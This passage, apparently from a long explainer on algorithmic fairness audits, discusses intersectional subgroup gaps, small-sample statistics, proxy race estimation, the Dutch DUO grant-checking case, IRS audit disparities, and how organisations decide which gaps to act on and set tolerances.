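| Both | 50% | 50% | |

An auditor who compares men with women, or Black people with white people, finds no gap. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, but it can happen without anyone intending it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fair often met their targets for single attributes but left large gaps between combined groups. In the police database tests, too, the false match rate was far higher for Black women than for Black people overall.

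Checking four combinations is easy, but ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024. Kearns and colleagues therefore turn the audit into a prediction problem. Among the people who should not have been flagged, the auditor tries to predict which ones the classifier flagged, using only their protected attributes. If a simple rule predicts this well, the people it picks out are a subgroup with an unusual false positive rate.

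This search is provably as hard as a learning problem for which nobody can expect a method that is both fast and guaranteed to succeed. Ordinary machine-learning methods often work anyway, but an audit that finds no mistreated subgroup may have missed one.

The same search can help repair a classifier. One program trains it, a second looks for the worst-treated subgroup, and the first retrains with a penalty for that subgroup's gap. Kearns and colleagues ran this for thousands of rounds on data about 1,994 American communities. The classifiers predicted which communities had high rates of violent crime, and subgroups were defined by 18 mostly racial attributes. The resulting classifiers ranged from a 12% error rate with some unfairness left to a 21% error rate with none. Always predicting "low crime" would be wrong 30% of the time. The researchers measured error and unfairness on the training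 data, so results on new communities could be worse.

Their measure of unfairness multiplies a subgroup's gap by its share of the data:

unfairness = share of all cases that belong to the subgroup and should not be flagged × |subgroup's false positive rate − overall false positive rate|

The 12% classifier had an unfairness of 0.025, which could mean a 25-point gap for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the data. But if a subgroup makes up 1% of the data, its unfairness cannot exceed 0.01, even if the classifier wrongly flags every member. Ferrara and colleagues repeat the objection that this gives small groups too little protection.

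### Groups too small to test

Groups get small quickly when they are defined by several traits at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong et al., 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are female. Of these, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. If a classifier misclassified two of the six, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate would run from about 4% to 78%. Auditors usually leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which hides how the classifier performs on them.

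Herlihy and colleagues estimate small groups' results with the help of larger, related ones. In simplified form, their regression is

group's rate = baseline + effects of age, sex and ethnicity + effects of their combinations

The model estimates the effect of being over 80 from all patients over 80, and the effect of being Hispanic from all Hispanic patients. A penalty keeps these effects small unless the data support larger ones. In the researchers' tests, this was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for groups with fewer than 25 people. It works less well when a small group differs from related groups. If a classifier fails only Hispanic women over 80, six such patients may be too few to overcome the penalty, and the estimate will then look normal.

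A simple significance test can miss a harmful bias in the same way. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants overall but 20% in one small group, and the audit includes only 20 honest members of that group. If the model flags four of them, the result isn't significant, because four or more would be flagged about 13% of the time at the overall rate. An auditor who ranked problems by p-value would put the newspaper filter's half-point gap, measured on 100,000 comments per town, far ahead of this 10-point gap.

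The number of people in the audit, twenty, may have little to do with the number the model affects. If 20,000 honest members of the group claim each year, the model wrongly flags 2,000 more of them than it would at the general rate. Combining five audits of the same size with the same result would make the gap clearly significant (z ≈ 3.3), so it helps to keep the data from each audit.

### Groups that nobody recorded

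An audit can also miss a large group if the operator doesn't know who belongs to it. The UK benefits department couldn't test its advances model by race because too few people had answered its questions about ethnicity. In the Netherlands, a similar lack of data helped hide discrimination for more than ten years.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe how the Dutch education agency, DUO, chose which students to check for misuse of grants. From 2012 to 2023 its algorithm scored more than 350,000 students using three simple rules, which gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, attended vocational education or lived near their parents. None of the rules used ethnicity, but together they singled out students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million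 in compensation.

When the cabinet apologised, there were still no hard figures on the students' backgrounds, and investigators had relied on surnames and impressions. The national statistics office then supplied the data. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), inspectors had visited students of non-European descent more often even when their risk scores were low, so the rules can't have been the only cause.

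Holstege and colleagues also tested a tool for auditors who have no data on ethnicity. It works in three steps:

1. Split the students repeatedly into clusters with similar characteristics, looking for clusters that the algorithm treats differently.
2. Compare the most unusual cluster with everyone else, using students the tool did not see in the first step.
3. Correct for the number of comparisons, so that the search doesn't turn chance differences into findings.

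The worst-affected cluster contained many vocational students who lived near their parents. The researchers present this as a success because it matches the groups in the official statistics, but "vocational and close to home" nearly restates DUO's own rules. The tool identified students worth asking about, and someone still had to find out that many of them had a non-European background.

Another approach is to estimate group membership. The US tax authority, the IRS, doesn't record race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, across about 148 million returns. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, and used self-reported race for some taxpayers to check the assumptions behind that range.

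Much of the gap arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers, again partly because of the label. The IRS designed its model for selecting these claimants to find overclaimed credits. In simulations, a model designed to find all unpaid tax selected Black claimants for audit at a lower rate than other claimants. Its audits found more unpaid tax, but each one cost more.

Estimating people's group membership can distort the measured gap between groups, even if every estimated probability is exactly right. Suppose a medical algorithm misses 40% of ill patients in group X and 20% of ill patients outside it. An auditor has a sample of 200 ill patients. Half have names that indicate an 80% chance of belonging to group X, and the other half have names that indicate a 20% chance.

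| Probability of belonging to group X | Patients in group X (missed) | Other patients (missed) | All missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 (32) | 20 (4) | 36 |
| 20% | 20 (8) | 80 (16) | 24 |

The auditor sees only the first and last columns. Weighting each patient by probability gives a false negative rate of (0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 24)/100 = 33.6% for group X and 26.4% for everyone else. The auditor therefore measures a gap of about 7 points, when the true gap is 20.

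Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues show in *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) that the distortion depends on how the errors in the probabilities differ between patients the algorithm missed and those it caught. In this example, 40 of the 60 missed patients belong to group X, but the probabilities for all 60 add up to only 33.6. An auditor can't observe that error without knowing who belongs to the group, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend recalculating the gap under a range of plausible errors. The distortion can also exaggerate a gap. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites mortgage studies in which estimated race made disparities look larger and others in which it made them look smaller.

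### Evidence from outside the audit

Complaints and court cases can reveal a problem before anyone has the data to measure it. Dutch journalists asked lawyers about students accused of misusing their grants. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports that 367 of the 376 students had a migrant background, and that DUO lost a quarter of such court cases. Only 32 of the 70 lawyers supplied information, and students who go to court may not be typical, so the survey couldn't measure the gap between groups. But finding that 98% of these students had a migrant background was a very good reason to investigate.

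Complaints are much less useful when a classifier selects people for something good. A student knows when an inspector comes to the door, but a patient whom the health algorithm did not select probably never learns that the programme exists. A hospital could therefore have gone for years without a complaint.

It then helps to check the label against data the classifier's designers did not choose. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests and blood pressure readings. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which revealed unpaid tax among people the IRS's model would not have selected. Random checks cost money and burden innocent people, but without them the operator learns only about the cases its system selects.

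People who know the affected group may be able to predict the fault. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Anyone who knew this when choosing a label would have had reason to doubt the label before the hospital scored any patients.

### Can anyone allege hidden bias?

If a classifier can pass every check and still be biased, it seems that a critic could keep accusing any operator of bias and no audit could clear the operator. Kearns and colleagues give an extreme version of this worry. If everyone the classifier got wrong counts as a group, the error rate in that group is 100%, so every imperfect classifier is "unfair" to some group.

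They answer that this accusation overfits the data. The group is defined only by the classifier's mistakes, so nobody can say which new people belong to it or test whether the classifier treats them badly. A critic should be able to define the group without looking at the errors. If a computer search found the group, the gap should also appear in data the search did not use, as the tool for the Dutch students requires. For example, if a search finds that a lender wrongly refuses left-handed widows under 40, the next thousand applications will usually show whether the pattern was a fluke.

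More data with the same label can't test an allegation that the label is biased. The critic should therefore say what the label gets wrong, for whom, and which other measurement would show it, because "the data might be biased somehow" is too vague to check. The claim about the health algorithm met this standard. It implied that Black patients would be sicker than white patients with the same score, and the manufacturer could have checked this against its own records.

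Sometimes the data that would settle an allegation of bias doesn't exist yet. The allegation is then a reason to collect it, and how strong a reason depends on the evidence behind the allegation and on what people stand to lose. European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, though the EU's AI Act may allow its use when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In the Dutch case, the statistics office could provide totals for whole groups, which could have cleared DUO without the agency keeping a record of any student's ethnicity.

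## How should an organisation decide which gaps to act on?

An organisation that audits a classifier thoroughly will usually find more gaps than its staff can fix. Ranking the gaps by how certain or how wide they are does not reliably put the most harmful ones first.

### Counting the people affected

Suppose a company runs two classifiers. One removes toxic posts from a social network, and the other screens job applications. Both make more mistakes about one group than about everyone else. The figures below are invented.

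| | Harmless posts | Qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed or refused, other people | 5.0% | 20% |
| Wrongly removed or refused, disadvantaged group | 5.5% | 25% |
| Gap | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| Audit sample per group | 100,000 | 200 |
| z | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Posts or applicants from the disadvantaged group each year | 10 million | 2,000 |
| Extra mistakes each year | 50,000 | 100 |

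Ranked by significance, the gap in removals comes first, because the hiring gap could easily be due to chance. Ranked by size, the hiring gap comes first, because it is ten times as wide. To compare the harm, the company needs two more numbers:

expected harm = gap × number of cases × harm per mistake

The removals outnumber the refusals by 500 to 1, so the hiring gap does more harm only if a wrongful refusal is over 500 times as bad as a wrongful removal. This is plausible. If it takes ten minutes to get a post restored, the group loses about 8,300 hours a year to removals. If each refused applicant spends three more months out of work, the applicants lose about 52,000 working hours. But if both gaps stay the same and the network also suspends some accounts, so that a small trader loses a month's work in one wrongful removal out of a hundred, that adds 80,000 lost hours and makes the removals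 the bigger problem.

Hours are a crude unit, and they leave out the insult of having a harmless post deleted. The estimates are only as precise as the audit. The 95% interval is about 30,000 to 70,000 for extra removals, and from 63 fewer to 263 more for refusals.

Ranking by total harm can also favour large groups over smaller, more marginalised ones. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) warn of this in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, which describes workshops where one practitioner suggested multiplying the harm to a group by its share of users. If another group had only 60 qualified applicants a year and a gap of 25 points, it would suffer 15 extra refusals, far fewer than the larger group's 100, but each of its members would bear five times as much extra risk. The company should therefore look at the extra risk per person as well as the total.

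### Four possible answers

Once the company has a list of potentially serious gaps, it still has to decide how much evidence it needs before acting. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a framework called Statistical Actionability, which combines four measurements:

- the size of the observed gap
- the probability that the true gap is large enough to justify action
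- the width of the confidence interval
- the number of relevant cases from the smaller group

The stakes and the downsides of acting and of waiting determine how strong the evidence has to be. The framework then gives one of four recommendations: "mitigate", "collect data", "monitor" or "no action". "Mitigate" means the evidence is good enough to act on now. "Collect data" is for a gap that could be important but has too little evidence, and "monitor" is for a weaker concern that doesn't yet justify a special effort.

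If the company would tolerate a gap of up to 0.2 points in removals, the true gap is almost certainly larger, so the company should reduce it. If it would tolerate up to 2 points in hiring, there is roughly a three-in-four chance that the true gap is larger, assuming all gaps were equally likely before seeing the data. With only 200 applicants per group, the company should probably collect more data.

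Fan and Wang used simulations to compare their framework with simpler rules. A false alarm means acting on a gap that didn't justify action, and missed bias means failing to act on one that did.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the observed gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Use the confidence interval alone | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Use a practical threshold alone | 29.4% | 30.1% | 1.395 |
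| Always mitigate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Statistical Actionability | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

The framework had the lowest value on the cost function, 19.2% below the rule that acts on the gap alone. But Fan and Wang chose to weight missed bias more heavily than a false alarm, and the section they cite for the cost function doesn't give the weights. A company with different priorities might get a different ranking.

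The cost also fell much less than the error rates did. If it came only from false alarms and missed bias, it should have fallen by at least 70%. Most of what remains probably comes from collecting data, monitoring and delay, so the framework seems to replace many mistakes with waiting. (It is also hard to see how a rule that always mitigates could miss any bias at all.)

The same pattern appeared when Fan and Wang applied the framework to 38 audits of standard research datasets. Acting on the gap alone would have led to mitigation in 32 audits, while the framework recommended it in 8. The framework moved 20 of the other 24 to "collect data" and 4 to "monitor". Nobody knows which of the 38 gaps were harmful, so the drop shows that the framework is stricter about when to mitigate, but not that it is right more often.

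Fan and Wang judged recommendations without knowing the right answer by resampling the test data many times and checking whether the recommendation stayed the same. They acknowledge that a stable recommendation can still be morally or legally wrong. For example, the health algorithm predicted cost instead of illness. Every resample of its patients would have contained the same misleading label, so an audit based on cost could have repeatedly recommended "no action".

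They also tested a calibrated version of the framework in five new settings. In four, its loss was within 2% of the lowest achievable. In the fifth, where bias was extremely rare, its loss was 54.5% above the lowest achievable because the framework delayed action for too long. Fan and Wang attribute this to a lack of evidence, but the uncalibrated version's loss was only 27.8% above the lowest achievable in the same setting, so the calibration must also have contributed. They accept that rare but serious cases may need precautionary action when the loss from waiting would be too great.

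### What companies do

Few companies seem to decide systematically which gaps to act on. Madaio and colleagues interviewed and ran workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The workshops were about which groups to test first. That decision comes before choosing which gaps to fix, and it limits which gaps a company can find.

The teams wanted to prioritise the worst harms, but most had no way to ask the people affected which harms were worst. They also considered how easily they could get data or fix a problem, which problems might go viral, and which customers mattered most. One team had quickly fixed a problem with British English, even though its speakers are not a marginalised group.

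Another team was building fraud detection for money-transfer companies. The fraud specialists wanted a strict model, and the business side wanted one that flagged fewer clients. A manager said that "the customer defines what is the best metric". The customer was the transfer company, and nobody had consulted the people whose payments the system might wrongly block.

More recent interviews suggest this hasn't changed much. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) spoke to 26 practitioners whose projects covered 23 countries. They found that fairness checks were inconsistent and that fairness was often a lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features.

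LinkedIn has described a more orderly process. Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) argue in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* that engineers shouldn't make major fairness trade-offs alone because they can't know enough about how people use a product. By default, the company's engineers only make sure that a score means the same thing for every group. Other staff decide whether the product should do more, for example by prompting recruiters to widen their search.

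Their worked example is a feature that recommends profiles similar to the one a user is viewing. Women with a given score attracted more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. The team first looked for a cause, but men and women were both well represented in the data, and none of the model's inputs seemed unjustified. It then tried remedies that didn't use gender, and used gender only when those failed.

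| Remedy | Gap remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Add general information about members | 13.1% |
| Add information chosen by the better of two automatic methods | 10.7% |
| Add gender to the model | 2.8% |
| Calibrate scores separately for men and women | 0% |

In a live experiment, separate calibration also reduced the gap and increased clicks and other actions on profiles by 2%. The new model would show women's profiles more often, so the team checked whether this led to more harassment. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and replied to slightly fewer messages. Reports of unwanted requests went from 4.7 to 4.6 per 100,000, too small a change to mean much. The company is reporting its own success, and most gaps won't have a remedy that also raises clicks.

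### When a fix makes things worse

The social network could close its gap by wrongly removing 5.5% of everyone's harmless posts. This would equalise the false positive rates without making anyone better off, which researchers call levelling down.

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department over discrimination in housing adverts, and agreed to bring the mix of people who saw each advert closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the deployed system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of adverts, with the system applied to one advert in each pair.

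Meta's system worked by the agreed measure. The racial mix was off by more than 10% in all 18 relevant tests without the system, and by less than 10% in all 18 with it. But with the system, the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six tests with a hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertising budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The tests were small, at $20 an advert, but they suggest that the lower reach and higher cost came from Meta's method rather than from fairness itself.

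Other methods can do more harm. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined threshold optimisation, which adjusts the thresholds until the groups' error rates match, and found that accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested ready-made fixes on a system that warns universities about students who may need support. One fix pushed every group's rate of positive predictions towards 50%. This cut the true positive rate for international students from 98% to 50%, and would have flagged about half of all students for support. Another fix changed nothing when the disadvantaged group was the majority, because its designers had assumed that group would be a minority.

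Fixes often help the disadvantaged group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found large, significant increases in that group's true positive rate in 22% to 88% of tasks, depending on the method. The advantaged group often lost something. That can be reasonable when places are limited, since an employer with 50 jobs can't hire more people from one group without hiring fewer from another. But a social network has no quota of posts to remove, so it can't justify treating one group worse on those grounds.

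A measure of the gap can't distinguish these cases, so the company should compare each group's results before and after a fix. It can also rule out levelling down in advance. In the simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), requiring a platform to show as many important adverts as before ensured that at least one group gained. For services that don't ration opportunities, LinkedIn's safeguard is to compare every group's results with a minimum standard, which a company can't meet by making its service worse for everyone else.

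### Who has to prove what

A good argument against case-by-case judgement is that an operator can nearly always find something in the context to excuse a gap, and it usually controls the data that could prove it wrong. For example, the UK benefits department counted a very low success rate among couples as a good result, and a fraud team described by Madaio and colleagues let its customer define success.

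Waiting for more data can also harm people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point hiring gap, the company would need about 1,100 qualified applicants per group. At 2,000 per group a year, that would take more than six months. If the gap is real, the company would wrongly reject about 55 more people from the disadvantaged group while it waited.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore proposes putting more of the burden on operators. A company whose model had a disparate impact would have to show that it had a business need for the model and that, before adopting the model, it had made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one.

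The argument against a duty to correct every gap is that it would waste effort and sometimes hurt people. Acting on the observed gap alone produced false alarms in 37% of the simulated cases that needed no action. Pfohl and colleagues showed that even the best possible model can have gaps, and that forcing its results to match across groups can mean giving some people worse predictions. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) calls reducing disparities "a fraught task", partly because closing a gap on one metric can open a gap on another.

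The two sides are partly arguing about different actions. The case against automatic correction is strong when the correction takes a lot of resources or could backfire, but much weaker when it takes few and is easy to reverse. Suppose recruiters reread every application that the hiring software narrowly rejected, whichever group it came from, and that this would take 100 hours a year and prevent half of the extra refusals. Even with only a one-in-four chance that the gap is real, the company could expect to refuse about 12 fewer qualified people. It could start rereading now and wait for better evidence before retraining the model.

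The operator should bear most of the burden of explaining a gap, because outsiders rarely have the scores, the labels or the right to run tests. A critic who shows a gap above the agreed tolerance shouldn't also have to identify its cause. The operator should then have to investigate by a fixed date, with a temporary safeguard in place if the possible harm is serious. Without a date, the operator could put off acting indefinitely by saying it needs more data. The operator could still conclude that the gap is justified, provided it publishes enough for others to check.

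### Who sets the tolerance, and when

Which gaps an organisation acts on depends on how large a gap it will tolerate, and somebody has to choose that limit. Engineers may not know enough about the consequences, and customers may benefit from a loose limit. The people the classifier scores have the most to lose, but companies seldom consult them about the limit.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to set limits on the gaps between groups in an imaginary credit-rating system. Their limits were stricter than the usual expert choices, a ratio of 80% or a difference of 10 points. They also wanted to protect people on grounds well beyond those in discrimination law. The participants disagreed with one another, so a lender couldn't simply adopt their answers, but the study is a good reason to doubt that the usual limits match what the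 public would accept.

The company can also base its tolerance on how much harm it will accept. If it accepts at most ten extra wrongful refusals a year, its tolerance for a group with 2,000 qualified applicants is 0.5 percentage points. For a group with only 100, the same limit would allow a 10-point gap, so the company also needs to limit the extra risk per person. Strict limits can be impossible to verify. Even with 2,000 qualified applicants from each group and identical observed error rates, the 90% interval for the gap would extend about 2 points either way. The company could still aim for 0.5 points, but it couldn't confirm from one year's data that it had succeeded.

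It is safer to choose the groups, the metric and the tolerance before seeing the results. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising a model's threshold brought the gap in false positive rates close to zero while the gap in false negative rates grew to nearly its maximum. Operators who chose the metric afterwards could report whichever result they preferred. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this to researchers who try many analyses and publish the one that gives the result they want. It recommends choosing groups and metrics on principle beforehand, and explaining the reason for discounting any published result.

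The company should not rule out later changes entirely, because audits also find problems that nobody had thought to look for. It should normally test such a finding on new data, though a serious harm may justify a safeguard straight away. It may also learn that keeping to a tolerance has greater drawbacks than expected. British police chiefs raised their face recognition threshold and later reversed the decision. If they had first agreed how many genuine leads they were willing to lose, outsiders could have judged whether the reversal was right.

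Setting a target in advance doesn't help if the target is badly designed. Meta's settlement set its targets in advance, including one that 81% of housing adverts should reach an audience whose racial mix was within 10% of the eligible audience's. But the settlement gave equal weight to every advert that had passed a minimum number of views. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political adverts that a platform could exempt the largest 19%, which accounted for 79% of all views. They didn't show that Meta had done this. The settlement also counted views instead of people, so if a platform showed a housing advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to the same woman, the audience would count as perfectly balanced.
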